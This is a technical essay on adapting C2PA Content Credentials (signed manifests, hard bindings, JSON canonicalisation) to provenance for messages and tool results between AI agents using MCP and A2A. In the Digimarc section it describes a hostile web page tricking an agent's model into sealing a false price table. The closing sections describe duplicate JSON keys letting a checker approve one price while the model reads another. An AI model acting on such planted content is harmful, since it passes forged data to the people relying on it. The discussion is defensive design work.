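# C2PA Content Credentials as a template for provenance in exchanges between AI agents

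## What Content Credentials are and what agents send each other

Content Credentials are signed records of the provenance of an image, video, recording or document, meaning where it came from and how it has changed. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, writes the specification for them. A camera that supports the system attaches a record to each photograph, an image generator can attach one that identifies its maker, and an editing program adds an entry when somebody crops the picture.

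AI agents raise a similar problem. An agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and does it by calling other software. Agents now hand work to other companies' agents, and material may pass through several programs before the last one acts on it. An agent exchange is any message, tool call, tool result or file that passes between an agent and another agent or a tool, and a hop is one such transfer. C2PA has worked for years on attaching a checkable history to media files. Some of its solutions use general cryptography and should work on any data, but others depend on assumptions about photographs and films and may fail for a price list that one program sends to another.

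### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A cryptographic hash function turns any string of bytes into a short value of fixed length. The common SHA-256 function always produces 256 bits, which programmers write as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same bytes always give the same hash, and in practice different bytes give different hashes. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so anyone who recorded a file's hash last week can compute it again today and detect a change of even one bit. The hash doesn't show how much the change matters, because an extra space in a price table and a falsified price both produce a new, unrelated value.

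A hash also does not protect against someone who can replace both the file and the hash. That requires a digital signature. The signer has two mathematically linked keys, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. Signing software hashes the data and uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash. Checking software then uses the public key to test whether the signature matches the data. A forger cannot produce a signature that passes without the private key. A successful check therefore establishes that the bytes are the ones the signer signed and that the signer had the private key, but not who the signer is.

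Certificates fill that last gap. A certificate is a short document that ties a public key to a named organisation. A certificate authority checks the name and signs the certificate. A higher authority may in turn have certified that authority's key, and so on up to a root that the checking software accepts in advance. C2PA uses X.509 certificates, which web browsers and signed PDF documents have relied on for decades (C2PA, 2025). However, C2PA keeps its own list of acceptable authorities instead of using the browsers' list.

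### What C2PA set out to do

Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded C2PA in February 2021, and companies still run it. Its technical specification, *Content Credentials*, states the aim as the "opt-in" adoption of provenance techniques worldwide. No one has to attach a credential, and the specification strongly encourages software makers to let creators control whether certain data goes into it. A file is therefore not suspect just because it has no credential. Most such files were made by people or programs that never took part, or had credentials that were lost on a platform.

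In C2PA, an assertion is an individual statement about a file. A claim lists the assertions, and the signer signs the claim. The assertions, claim and signature together form the manifest, the technical name for a Content Credential. The manifest describes an asset, which is a file or stream of data. The C2PA glossary counts cloud-native and dynamically generated data as files. The participants, called actors, may be people, hardware or software. These definitions do not exclude a table that a database generates for an agent.

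Successive versions of the specification have moved in the same direction. Version 2.0 (January 2024) established an official list of trusted certificate authorities. C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2024) dates version 2.1 to 20 September 2024. Version 2.2 (May 2025) added a standard interface for recovering lost manifests, and version 2.3 (December 2025) added support for live video streaming and for manifests inside unstructured text files. The latest is version 2.4 (April 2026), which imgkey's *Specifications index*, a list of image-provenance standards, also lists as current. The design started with finished picture files, and support for text and streams, which make up most of what agents send, came late.

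A validator, the software that checks a C2PA credential, looks at whether the statements are correctly formed, whether anyone has tampered with them, whether they belong to the asset in question, and whether the signer's certificate leads back to a known trust list. C2PA's guiding principles rule out "value judgments" on whether provenance data is good or bad, and C2PA also rules out judging whether the data is true. Suppose a photographer stages a scene and takes the picture with a C2PA camera. The credential is valid because it records which camera took the picture and that the pixels have not changed since. A reporter would still have to find out whether the scene was genuine.

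C2PA also allows for gaps in a file's history. Someone may edit a file with a program that does not update the record, and a later program may then attach a new credential. According to the paper, a recipient can still trust the asset if they trust the newest signer. This is reasonable when the signer is a newspaper, but less so when it is an automated service that the recipient first encountered a minute ago. Agents therefore need the earlier links in the history more than newspaper readers do.

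### The protocols agents use

Two open protocols now serve as standards for this traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, connects an agent to a tool such as a database, a search service or a shop's ordering system. By July 2026, developers were downloading its software kits more than 400 million times a month, four times the rate at the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The current version, 2026-07-28, is named after its release date. The next is due on 30 March 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026).

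MCP messages are JSON, a text format of named fields and values. The agent's software sends a tool call with the tool's name and arguments, and the server that runs the tool sends back a result. In the example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the call names a weather tool and the location New York, and the result is a few lines of text giving the temperature and sky conditions. A result can also contain images, audio, links to files or structured data. A server that returns structured data should repeat it as plain text for older clients, so one result may contain the same data twice.

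A recipient can learn very little from such a result about where it came from. The rules for tools provide no field for a signature or a hash. An item may include its intended audience, its priority and the time it was last modified, and an embedded file has an address. Since the July release, each request should name the client software and each result should name the server in the message's metadata, according to the list of changes in Model Context Protocol (2026). Previously, client and server identified themselves once at the start of a session. The same metadata field can hold tracing identifiers that engineers use to follow one job across several systems. All this is useful for finding faults, but the names are self-reported, and Zuplo, which sells gateways for this kind of traffic, cautions in its glossary against basing security decisions on them.

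A draft extension for transferring files comes a little closer to C2PA. It includes an optional SHA-256 digest (a hash), and a client must discard a downloaded file if the digest does not match. But the digest comes from the same server as the file. Model Context Protocol states that a server can supply a harmful file with a matching digest, and that clients must still treat downloads as untrusted.

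The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to each other. Google launched it in April 2025 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation. The current version, 1.0, came out in March 2026 and was the first stable release. In August the project joined MCP at a neutral host, the Agentic AI Foundation. The foundation's announcement, *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A. Shopping agents and merchants' agents, for example, use A2A to communicate about products, prices and order fulfilment, while a separate protocol authorises the payment.

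An A2A client sends a message made of one or more parts, each of which is text, the raw bytes of a file, a link to a file, or structured data. The remote agent either replies directly or opens a task, a unit of work with an identifier and a state such as "working" or "completed". The output of a task is an artifact, which is also made of parts. One design principle in A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is opaque execution, which means that agents cooperate without revealing their plans or how their tools work. According to Ghumare (2026) in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, the client sees a description of the remote agent, a task identifier and the states the task passes through, but the protocol gives it no information about the tools the remote agent calls. Opaque execution makes commercial sense, since few companies want to expose their suppliers and methods to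 every customer, but it is awkward for provenance because the protocol leaves out the sources of an answer.

The field lists in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* confirm this. A message has an identifier, a role, optional references to other tasks and a free-form map of metadata. The role distinguishes only the client's side from the server's. Parts and artifacts also have metadata maps, but none of the three has a field for a signature or a hash. The signature field is on the agent card, the JSON file in which an operator publishes an agent's name, skills and address. Before signing, the operator's software puts the card into a canonical form, with fixed field order and spacing, so that two copies with the same content yield the same bytes. In the second part of the guide, Ghumare explains that a valid signature shows that the card is intact, but the client still has to decide whether to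 deal with the organisation behind the key. The signature also covers only the card, not anything the agent sends afterwards.

Both protocols have room for a provenance record. Developers can put what they like in the metadata, and each protocol has an extension mechanism through which two parties can agree on what an entry means. But agents lack a common format for the record and common rules for checking it. C2PA has supplied both for media files.

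### A purchase through two agents

In this example, a company's purchasing agent, P, has to choose a supplier. P asks another company's research agent, R, to compare the candidates. R calls a database tool, D, which returns a 400-byte price table in JSON, and a web tool, W, which returns a page of 8,000 characters. R uses these to produce a 300-word summary and a PNG chart, and sends both to P. P reads them and places an order through another tool, T. If the agents talk to each other over A2A and to their tools over MCP, the main transfers look like this.

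| Hop | Content | Form | Information about origin in the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| P to R | Request to compare suppliers | A2A message with a text part | Message identifier, role of sender |
| D to R | 400-byte price table | MCP tool result | Server's name for itself |
| W to R | Page of 8,000 characters | MCP tool result | Server's name for itself |
| R to P | 300-word summary and PNG chart | A2A artifact with two parts | Artifact identifier, free-form metadata |
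| P to T | Order | MCP tool call | Client's name for itself |

The connections offer some protection. Over HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, R's software can check the certificate of D's server and be fairly sure that the table arrived as D sent it. P can do the same with R. But this assurance lasts only as long as the connection and covers only one hop. Once R has the table, it has nothing to pass on that would convince P that these 400 bytes came from D. An auditor who looks into the order six months later has only the logs that each company chose to keep.

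A record fit for the purpose would let P or the auditor answer four questions about each item:

- Who produced it?
- From what?
- Has anyone changed it since?
- Who says so?

The first question is harder than it looks because, while D's operator produced the price table and R produced the summary, W only fetched its page, which a third party wrote. A record naming W as the author would be wrong, and W may lack the evidence to name the third party. On the second question, the summary draws on both the table and the page, while the chart may draw on the table alone. The difference would matter to P if the page turned out to be a supplier's own advertisement. The third question covers innocent changes as well as hostile ones. For example, R may drop columns from the table before using it, and a gateway between two companies may change the spacing in the JSON.

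The fourth question matters most. R could answer the first three by itself, by signing a statement that it had used a particular table from D and a particular page from W. P would then have only R's word for everything, though R could not later deny having given it. If D had signed its table and R passed that signature along, P could check D's contribution without relying on R. This second arrangement works only if D's operator takes part and R is willing to reveal its source.

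Under either arrangement, P still couldn't tell whether the prices were right. If D's table is a year out of date, its signatures will still verify. If R's model misreads a figure and recommends the wrong supplier, every check will still pass, because R did write that summary and nobody has altered it. But P could catch the second mistake if the signed table came with the summary and something on P's side compared the two.

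## The manifest, a signed record of one output

A C2PA manifest has a fixed format that defines what the signature covers and what it means. If D's operator signed the price table with a generic signature tool instead, P would have to find out both. The software that builds a manifest is called the claim generator, and the signer is usually the company that makes or runs that software.

### How software makes a manifest

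The claim generator first writes the assertions. Each is a small, labelled block of data, usually in CBOR, a more compact binary alternative to JSON. C2PA reserves labels that start with "c2pa" for its own assertions. Anyone else can define a custom assertion and label it with their internet domain written backwards, such as com.litware. A standard manifest needs at least two assertions: a hash that ties it to its data, and an account of how the data was produced.

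Next, the claim generator hashes each assertion and lists the hashes in the claim, so the signature needs to cover only the claim. If anyone changes an assertion, its hash no longer matches the list, and if they change the list too, the signature no longer matches the claim. Listing hashes also allows redaction. A later program that uses the asset to make something new can delete a confidential assertion from the old manifest without invalidating the old signature. The program must record the deletion in its own claim, and it may not delete the account of actions or the hash of the data. The deleted assertion's hash remains, so an outsider could hash likely contents until one matched. To prevent this, the claim generator can add 16 or 32 random bytes to an assertion before hashing it.

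The claim is also in CBOR, with strict encoding rules so that the same claim always produces the same bytes. The software signs it with COSE, the standard for signing CBOR data, using one of a few common algorithms such as ES256 or Ed25519. The resulting structure contains the signature, the signer's certificate and any intermediate certificates that a validator needs to trace that certificate back to a root.

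The software should then obtain a trusted time-stamp. It sends a hash of the signature to a time-stamping authority, an outside service that adds the current time, signs the result and returns it. This proves that the signature existed at that moment. Without a time-stamp, a manifest stops being valid when its certificate expires or the issuer revokes it. With one, it can stay valid indefinitely, which matters to an auditor who looks at P's order much later. The signer's signature does not cover the time-stamp, a weakness that validators have to deal with.

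All these pieces go into a JUMBF container, a format from the JPEG family of standards that nests labelled boxes inside one another. The assertions, the claim and the signature each have a box, and the larger box around them is the manifest. The outermost box is the manifest store, which can also hold earlier manifests. C2PA prefers existing standards to new ones, so that companies can fit the system into what they already run. It considered using CBOR for the whole manifest, but CBOR has no ready way to mark a piece of data inside it as, say, JSON or a JPEG picture. JUMBF is a natural choice for image software, but developers of agents work mostly in JSON and would have to add a JUMBF reader.

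Finally, the software either embeds the manifest store in the asset or stores it separately. C2PA gives three common reasons for storing it separately: the file format has no room for it, the manifest is larger than the content, or nobody should modify the asset. The second reason certainly applies to D's table, and the third probably does too, since R's software may reject a table with unexpected fields. D could instead put the manifest, or its address, in the metadata of the MCP result, where R's software could check it without passing it to the language model.

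### Created and gathered assertions

The claim has two lists of assertions. The "created" list holds the signer's own statements. The "gathered" list holds assertions the claim generator received from elsewhere, such as a caption a user typed. The signature protects both lists against later changes, but the signer is responsible only for the created list. The hash that ties the manifest to its data must be in the created list.

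In its implementation guidance, C2PA recommends reading a manifest as a series of sentences that begin "Signer asserts that". In one example, a photograph's manifest gives a position from the camera's GPS receiver. The manifest doesn't prove that the position came from the receiver, so a reader has to rely on the signer's claim. Under the guidance, a signer puts text entered by users in the created list if willing to take responsibility for it, and in the gathered list otherwise.

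This division solves part of the problem with W, the web tool, which fetches pages that other people wrote. W's operator can vouch that W received these 8,000 characters from a certain address at a certain time, so that statement belongs in the created list. The page may also include an author's name and a publication date, which W can pass on in the gathered list without its operator vouching for them. P's software has to keep the two lists separate, because displaying both under the heading "signed by W" would make the author's name look better supported than it is.

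An assertion can also note where its contents came from, with codes for the signer, a person who typed them in, or an outside server. If D buys its prices from a market-research firm, it can record that, but the record is again D's own statement, which the firm has not signed.

### How the data came about

The actions assertion gives the required account of the data's origin. It lists what software did to the asset, and it must start with either "created", for something new, or "opened", for an existing asset that somebody is about to edit. Most of the other standard actions, such as cropping, dubbing and colour adjustment, come from media editing. A few would suit data. R could use "deleted" when it drops columns from the price table, but it would need a custom action for sorting the rows. A separate field records whether the list is complete. If that field is missing, validators should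 assume that the software may have done other things.

A "created" action needs a digital source type, which classifies the origin of the content. Most of the values come from a vocabulary kept by the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. They include separate values for camera captures, human edits and media generated by a trained model. C2PA has added a separate value for model output in a data format such as CSV, which would cover a machine-learning model's forecast of next year's prices.

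Manifests on actual AI output can be very short. Glama's *mtl-c2pa-mcp*, a catalogue page for a program that reads manifests, shows a summary of one from an MP3 file made with Lyria, Google's music generator. It records that Google's generative AI created the track and that Google then applied an inaudible watermark. Both actions have the source type for model-generated media. The signer is Google LLC. The summary gives the version of the library that built the manifest but not the name of the model that made the music.

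Version 2.4 of the specification has a dedicated AI-disclosure assertion for such details. The assertion's only mandatory field is the type of model, according to C2PA's July 2026 white paper *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content*. Optional fields give the model's name, an identifier such as a web address, the scientific domain of the content and the level of human oversight. An action or an ingredient must refer to the assertion, so that a reader knows which piece of work the model did.

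R could use this assertion for its summary. P could then use the name and identifier to see which model wrote the text, and treat summaries from a weak model with more caution. The oversight field fits less well, because the white paper's example value, "prompt_guided", suggests a person who writes a prompt and looks at the result. R's prompt came from P, and perhaps no person saw it.

### A manifest for the price table

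The table below shows a manifest that D could issue for its 400 bytes of JSON, with example.com standing in for the domain of D's operator.

| Part | Field | Value | Defined by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | `instanceID` | A new unique identifier | C2PA |
| Claim | `claim_generator_info` | "D price service", version 4.1 | C2PA |
| Claim | `alg` | `sha256` | C2PA |
| Claim | `created_assertions` | Address and hash of each of the three assertions below | C2PA |
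| Claim | `signature` | Address of the signature box | C2PA |
| `c2pa.hash.data` | `hash` | SHA-256 hash of the 400 bytes | C2PA |
| `c2pa.hash.data` | `pad` | Empty | C2PA |
| `c2pa.actions.v2` | `action` | `c2pa.created` | C2PA |
| `c2pa.actions.v2` | `when` | Date and time of the query | C2PA |
| `c2pa.actions.v2` | `softwareAgent` | Name and version of the database software | C2PA |
| `c2pa.actions.v2` | `digitalSourceType` | The IPTC's term for data-driven media | IPTC |
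| `c2pa.actions.v2` | `allActionsIncluded` | `true` | C2PA |
| `com.example.tool-call` | `tool` | `compare_prices` | D's operator |
| `com.example.tool-call` | `arguments_hash` | Hash of the arguments R sent | D's operator |
| `com.example.tool-call` | `prices_as_of` | Date of the newest price in the table | D's operator |
| Signature | Algorithm | ES256 | COSE |
| Signature | Certificates | The operator's certificate and any intermediate ones | X.509 |
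| Signature | Time-stamp | Signed time from an outside authority | RFC 3161 |

Most of this fits easily. The source type is a little awkward because the IPTC wrote its terms for media, and D's table is the result of a database query. The value for model-generated data would be false here, since no model was involved.

The custom assertion contains what an agent most needs to know about a tool result. Standard fields can identify the software, but they have no place for the name of the tool R called or its arguments. Without the arguments, R could ask D for the prices of one region and present the table to P as the prices of another, and D's signature would still verify. A hash of the arguments lets P check them if R reveals them and otherwise keeps them private, provided D adds random bytes before hashing so that nobody can find the arguments by guessing. C2PA can also record complete inputs,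 such as prompts, as ingredients. The date of the prices lets P's software reject old data, as long as D gives the date honestly.

R has a model version to report, but D doesn't because it has no model. R could put the version in the name, as the white paper's example does with "ExampleDiffusion v4". A separate field for the exact version would have to be custom.

C2PA lets anybody define custom fields, and a validator will confirm that nobody has changed them, but P's software can't interpret a field without a rule for its label. If a thousand tool operators each invent a label for the hash of the arguments, P needs a thousand rules. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP and A2A, could fix this by defining a shared label. That would be far less work than designing a new signed format.

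D's operator should sign the claim. Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024), a companion specification, explains that the claim signature normally comes from the vendor of the software or hardware that made the claim, which for a photograph is often the camera's manufacturer. For a hosted service such as D, the signer has to be the company that runs the service, because the maker of the database software knows nothing about the prices in it. The specification also defines an identity assertion, which lets another party document its role with its own credential. The market-research firm that supplies D's prices could add one, but the assertion should cover at least the hash of the data, so the firm would have to sign each new table that D produced. A firm that delivers a price file once a month is unlikely to do that.

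### Size and signing time

C2PA's guidance recommends making manifests as infrequently as possible, because making one is "not a lightweight operation" and having fewer makes validation easier. It suggests making them at significant events, such as when an asset is first created or is exported from an editing program.

One drawback of the manifest is its size. In a JPEG file the manifest comes before the image data, so the software has to fix the manifest's length before it knows how long the signature will be. It reserves space, fills in the signature later and leaves the rest as padding. The specification recommends initially reserving 25 kilobytes, about 60 times the size of D's table. A bare ES256 signature takes only 64 bytes, but the same box also has to hold the certificates, the time-stamp and a record that the certificate has not been revoked.

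A manifest stored separately needs no such reserve, but it would still be much larger than the table. Under the layout rules, the boxes and labels in D's manifest take up about 450 bytes before they contain anything. The claim, the assertions and the bare signature add roughly a kilobyte. A certificate typically adds about another kilobyte, and a time-stamp often comes with certificates of its own. The total would probably be 5 kilobytes or more, over ten times the size of the table. Because MCP messages are text, the manifest would also have to be sent in base64, which encodes bytes as ordinary characters and adds a third to the length. C2PA allows compressed manifests, and the guidance suggests them when the manifest is large and the asset small, but the specification forbids combining them with the simple data hash that D's manifest uses.

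Five kilobytes is negligible to send over a network, but it adds up for a company that stores the records of millions of calls. Much of it is repetition, because D's certificates are the same every time. A photograph needs its certificates with it because it may be opened years later on a computer that has no record of the signer. R is in regular contact with D and could fetch the certificates once, so a format for agents could send a short reference to them, and the auditor's archive could keep one full copy.

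The guidance gives two reasons for the delay, the signature itself and the possible need to fetch credentials from online services, but no timings. An ordinary server computes an ES256 signature in well under a millisecond. Requests to other companies' servers take far longer, so they account for most of the delay. D can reuse a certificate status response while it remains current, but every signature needs its own time-stamp. If D keeps its private key in a cloud key service, which the guidance mentions as good practice, every signature also needs a network request to that service.

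D could shorten the wait by sending the signed table immediately and getting the time-stamp afterwards. C2PA supports this with the update manifest, which adds information to an existing record when the content hasn't changed. P can accept a manifest without a time-stamp while D's certificate is current, and the auditor gets the time-stamped version. The update needs its own signature, but nobody has to wait for it.

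### Signing per call, per task or per deliverable

In the purchase example, signing per call would produce four manifests from three signers: D for the table, W for the page, and R for the summary and the chart. P could then check each company's contribution separately. A research job with 500 tool calls would produce more than 500 manifests, and R or P would have to validate them all.

With per-task signing, R would issue one manifest when the job is finished. R could use C2PA's collection assertion, which lists a hash for each file, to cover the table, the page, the summary and the chart with one signature. This takes little effort, but the manifest would be R's statement about all four, and P would again have only R's claim about what D sent. C2PA also warns that the list need not include every file in a folder, so someone could add another file without invalidating the record.

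Signing each deliverable separately, with one manifest for the summary and another for the chart, comes closest to C2PA's advice to sign rarely. P can then forward the chart to a colleague with its own record and without the rest. For D, though, the table is the deliverable. D sees only the call and can't know whether its answer will end up in an order worth a million dollars. C2PA's advice was meant for editing programs, which would otherwise sign after every brush stroke, so it gives a tool operator little reason to leave results unsigned.

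D can sign each distinct result once. If its prices change daily and many customers ask for the same table, one manifest can serve all of them until the next morning. This works only if the manifest contains nothing about the individual call, so D would have to leave out the hash of the arguments if customers phrase their requests differently. D's operator would then do better to keep two records, a manifest for the table and a short receipt for each call. The receipt could contain the hashes of the arguments and the table. It wouldn't need a JUMBF container or, for most calls, an outside time-stamp.

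### Digimarc's server for agent workflows

At least one company sells C2PA records for agents. In May 2026 Digimarc, a watermarking firm, announced an MCP server that agents and the software around them can call to stamp, verify, log, audit and retrieve provenance records. According to the company's account in Help Net Security's *Digimarc adds provenance, audit, and verification controls for AI agent workflows*, customers do not have to manage the cryptography themselves, and Digimarc can add a watermark in case other software removes the manifest.

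The server issues a seal only if the agent's identity, the item's integrity and the request's timing all meet set criteria. These checks are meant to prevent misuse of the signing system, since C2PA's guidance warns that anyone who can misuse such a system can obtain valid signatures on whatever they like. But the checks may not be enough if the agent has been tricked. If a hostile web page causes R's model to request a seal for a false table, the request still comes from R, the table is intact and the timing may be normal.

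Ken Sickles, Digimarc's chief product officer, said that provenance has to be "atomic with the agent's work" and that the runtime, the software that runs the agent, has to enforce it. This is sensible because a model left to call a sealing tool on its own will sometimes fail to do so. Enforcement also adds a request for every item sealed. The article doesn't specify whose certificate signs the records. If it is Digimarc's, P would learn that Digimarc had sealed the table and would have to rely on Digimarc's checks to link it to D.

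There is little evidence of use. Digimarc launched the server with "a select group of early build partners", but the article does not name them or give figures for customers, seals or speed. The program on the Glama page is also an MCP server, but it is unconnected with Digimarc and only reads manifests. Its developers call it experimental and advise against relying on it for legal evidence or compliance. The formats they list are audio, images, video and PDF, which would cover R's PNG chart but not D's JSON table.

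## Hard bindings, which tie a record to exact bytes

The hard binding prevents somebody from attaching D's manifest to a different price table, which the signature alone would not stop. C2PA requires every standard manifest to have exactly one hard binding, an assertion that contains a hash of the asset's data. A validator hashes the data it has received and compares the result with the hash in the assertion. If the two match, the manifest belongs to this asset and nobody has modified the asset since the binding was made. The test is deliberately strict, so a resized or recompressed copy of a picture fails even if it looks identical to the original.

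### Leaving the manifest out of its own hash

When a manifest is stored separately from its asset, the hash can cover every byte. When the manifest is inside the file, the hash can't cover every byte, because the manifest contains the hash and writing it into the file would change the bytes being hashed. C2PA solves this by having the hash skip part of the file, called an exclusion range. The assertion records the range's start and length. In the specification's example, the range starts at byte 9,960 and is 4,213 bytes long, so a validator hashes everything before byte 9,960 and everything from byte 14,173 to the end.

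As with the signature, the claim generator first reserves space for these two numbers, using zeros and at least 16 bytes of padding. Once it has embedded the unfinished manifest, it enters the real numbers and shortens the padding to compensate. It then hashes the assertion for the claim and signs.

Anyone can alter the bytes in an exclusion range without changing the hash. C2PA therefore allows only the manifest store and descriptive metadata there, and recommends using a single range where possible. The claim generator must ensure that nothing an attacker writes into the range can materially change how software interprets the asset.

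Byte ranges work for any data, but C2PA recommends them only for formats without an internal structure that it can use. Many media files consist of labelled parts, which C2PA calls boxes. For these files, the assertion lists the boxes by name, with a hash for each box or for several neighbouring ones. The validator finds the manifest by its label, so the manifest's position and length no longer matter. MP4 video uses a variant that also hashes the position of each top-level box, so that a validator can detect if they have been rearranged. Word documents and e-books are ZIP archives, so the claim generator hashes each file inside, and it hashes the archive's directory so that a validator can detect added files.

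The system works as designed for R's chart, which is a PNG. A PNG file is a series of chunks that hold data such as the picture's dimensions and pixels. R's software adds the manifest as a chunk named `caBX`, preferably before the pixels, and hashes the other chunks. A2A's JSON messages carry the file as a base64 string. A gateway that reformats the message doesn't change that string, so P's software decodes exactly the bytes that R signed. C2PA also marks the chunk as unsafe to copy. Under PNG's rules, an editor that changes the pixels and doesn't recognise the chunk should drop it, so P would get a chart with no record rather than a chart with a false one.

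If the chart also has a text chunk that names an author, the hash protects the name from later changes. But R has not vouched for the name, because it is not in the manifest's "created" list.

### Manifests in plain text

The summary is 300 words of text and has no chunk that could hold a manifest. Version 2.3 instead encodes the manifest as variation selectors, invisible Unicode characters that normally choose between forms of the preceding character, such as a plain and a coloured heart. There are 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte, so the claim generator can turn every byte of the manifest into one selector. For example, byte 67 becomes U+E0133. The generator encodes a 13-byte header in the same way and puts it before the manifest. The header contains an identifying code, a version number and the manifest's length. The header and manifest normally go at the end of the text,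 after another invisible character that marks where they start. A person sees only the summary, but copying and pasting it also copies the record.

To check the text, a validator leaves out the invisible block, converts the rest to a standard Unicode form called NFC and hashes the result. Unicode can store "é" as one character or as "e" followed by an accent, and different systems use different forms, but NFC makes them the same. It does not undo other small changes, so a program that replaces straight quotation marks with curly ones breaks the binding.

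The method turns a 5-kilobyte manifest into more than 5,000 invisible characters, which occupy nearly 20 kilobytes in UTF-8, about ten times the size of the summary. P's software should remove the block before its model reads the text, or the model will have to process all of it. R also has to be careful not to copy the block when it quotes a signed passage, because version 2.3 defines a failure code for text with more than one valid block.

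Unicode experts Constable and Hadley (2026) object to the method, mainly because they think plain text is the wrong place for metadata. *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, their discussion paper for the committee that maintains Unicode, argues that C2PA uses valid characters in a way the Unicode standard does not permit. It cites the committee's experience with earlier schemes for hidden information, such as language tags, several of which the committee deprecated or abandoned. Constable and Hadley concede that C2PA's version is unlikely to disturb searching or the display of text.

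In version 2.4, the invisible block is a last resort, according to the documentation of *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a library that implements it. Text now has two other methods, which Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* also supports. A web page can include the manifest, or a link to it, in its HTML header. Source code and similar files can carry a visible block inside a comment, with either the manifest or its address. For this structured text, the hash covers the raw bytes without conversion, because such files normally stay the same on disk.

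None of the three suits D's price table. The formats listed for another library, *c2pa-structured-text 0.1.1*, include Python, YAML, SQL and XML but not JSON, which has no comments. Invisible characters after the closing brace would make the JSON invalid, and a strict parser would reject it. D therefore has to store the manifest separately, either in a manifest repository, as C2PA's implementation guidance suggests for such formats, or in the metadata of the MCP result. The hash then covers all 400 bytes of the table and needs no exclusion range. R's software has to keep the two together from then on, because the table contains no pointer to the manifest.

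### The same prices in different bytes

Suppose D sends a row as `{"supplier":"A","price":100.0}` and R's software ends up with `{"price":100,"supplier":"A"}`. The data is the same and nobody has tampered with it. A gateway written in Go could cause the change just by parsing the message into a map and writing it out again, because Go's standard library sorts a map's keys and drops the unneeded decimal. But the first version is 30 bytes and the second is 28, so their hashes don't match and D's hard binding fails.

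Putting the row into a canonical form before hashing, as operators do with A2A's agent cards before signing, avoids this. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman (2020), in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, define such a form for JSON, also known as RFC 8785. The software parses the data, removes the spacing between elements and writes numbers and strings by JavaScript's rules. It then sorts the fields of every object by name and encodes the result in UTF-8. The row comes out like this:

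| Step | D's version | R's version |
|---|---|---|
| As received | `{"supplier":"A","price":100.0}` | `{"price":100,"supplier":"A"}` |
| After rewriting the numbers | `{"supplier":"A","price":100}` | `{"price":100,"supplier":"A"}` |
| After sorting the fields | `{"price":100,"supplier":"A"}` | `{"price":100,"supplier":"A"}` |

JCS is an informational document, not an official internet standard, but designers of agent systems already use it. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026), a draft format for records of tool calls, applies it to each receipt before signing. JCS also allows a signature to sit inside the JSON it protects. The checking software removes the signature field, canonicalises the rest and verifies the signature against the result. This has the same effect as an exclusion range, but identifies the excluded part by name rather than by position.

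C2PA's data hash has no canonicalisation step for JSON, but D can canonicalise its table before sending it and make an ordinary data hash of the resulting bytes, since canonical JSON is still valid JSON. If a gateway rewrites the table, R's software can canonicalise its copy and give the result to a standard validator. D should include a custom assertion that the table was canonical when signed, to indicate that R's software may canonicalise its copy.

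### What canonicalisation can't repair

If a gateway rounds a price from 99.95 to 100, cuts off the last rows or leaves out a column, no later processing can restore the lost information. The hash check then correctly fails. R's software can detect that its table differs from the one D signed, but not whether the table has lost a footnote or the cheapest supplier.

Some harmless changes also change the hash. JCS keeps the order of lists, so a program that sorts the rows by price changes the hash. This is often right, since the order may be a ranking. JCS also leaves strings as they are, without the conversion to NFC that C2PA uses for plain text. If one program stores the "ü" in a supplier's name as one character and another stores it as two, the hashes differ. Rundgren and colleagues give the example of a parser that turns the string "2019-01-28T07:45:10Z" into a date and later writes it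 back with ".000" after the seconds, which changes the string but not the time.

A more dangerous fault is that JCS can miss real changes. It treats numbers as double-precision values, which hold about 16 significant digits. A typical parser turns 9007199254740993 into 9007199254740992 without warning, so the two have the same canonical form and the same hash. If the table used such long numbers as product codes, R could order the wrong item. Rundgren and colleagues require software to represent numbers beyond this precision as strings, and they warn that rounding also affects decimal money amounts. D should therefore put its prices in quotation marks. It also has to choose a fixed number of decimal places, because "100.0" and "100" are different strings and would produce different hashes.

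### Checking before the model reads the table

Once R has the table, its software assembles the input for the language model, which may contain the operator's instructions, P's request, the price table, the page from W and the results of earlier steps. The model receives all of this in its context window as one sequence of tokens, so there is no longer a separate asset that a validator could hash. The software may also have reformatted the JSON as a table or shortened it to save space. R can't sensibly leave the check to the model, which would have to copy out the table character by character and send it to a hashing tool. A single copying error would make a genuine table look forged.

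So the software between the network connection and the model has to do the checking. Rundgren and colleagues require an application to check the format, the contents and the signature before it acts on signed JSON, and to abort if any of these checks fails. For R, acting on the data begins when the model reads it. A suitable procedure would be:

1. Save the table exactly as it arrived, together with its manifest.
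2. Parse the table and reject it if an object contains the same field name twice.
3. Check the manifest and compare its hash with that of the table.
4. Build the model's input from the copy that passed, with a note of who signed it.
5. Keep the saved table and manifest outside the context window for P or an auditor.

The second step guards against programs reading the same text differently. Given `{"price":100,"price":900}`, some parsers keep the first price and others keep the last, so the checker could approve 100 while the model reads 900. Farley warns of a similar attack in which two programs canonicalise the same data differently, so the verified bytes differ from the signed ones.

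MCP makes the fourth step harder because the result may contain the table twice, as structured data and as text, and a gateway could change only one copy. If R's software checks the text but gives the model the structured copy, it hasn't verified what the model reads. The software should discard one copy, or canonicalise both and compare them. The text copy is the better one to check against the raw hash because it is sent as a JSON string, which decodes to the same characters even if a gateway changes the escape codes.

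R's software should treat a missing manifest differently from a failed hash. Most tools do not sign their results today, so R would get little work done if its software refused all unsigned data. The software can label such data and pass it on. A hash mismatch means something has changed since signing, so the software should withhold the table and ask D for it again. It should do so before the model sees the table, because deleting the text afterwards doesn't undo decisions the model has already based on it.

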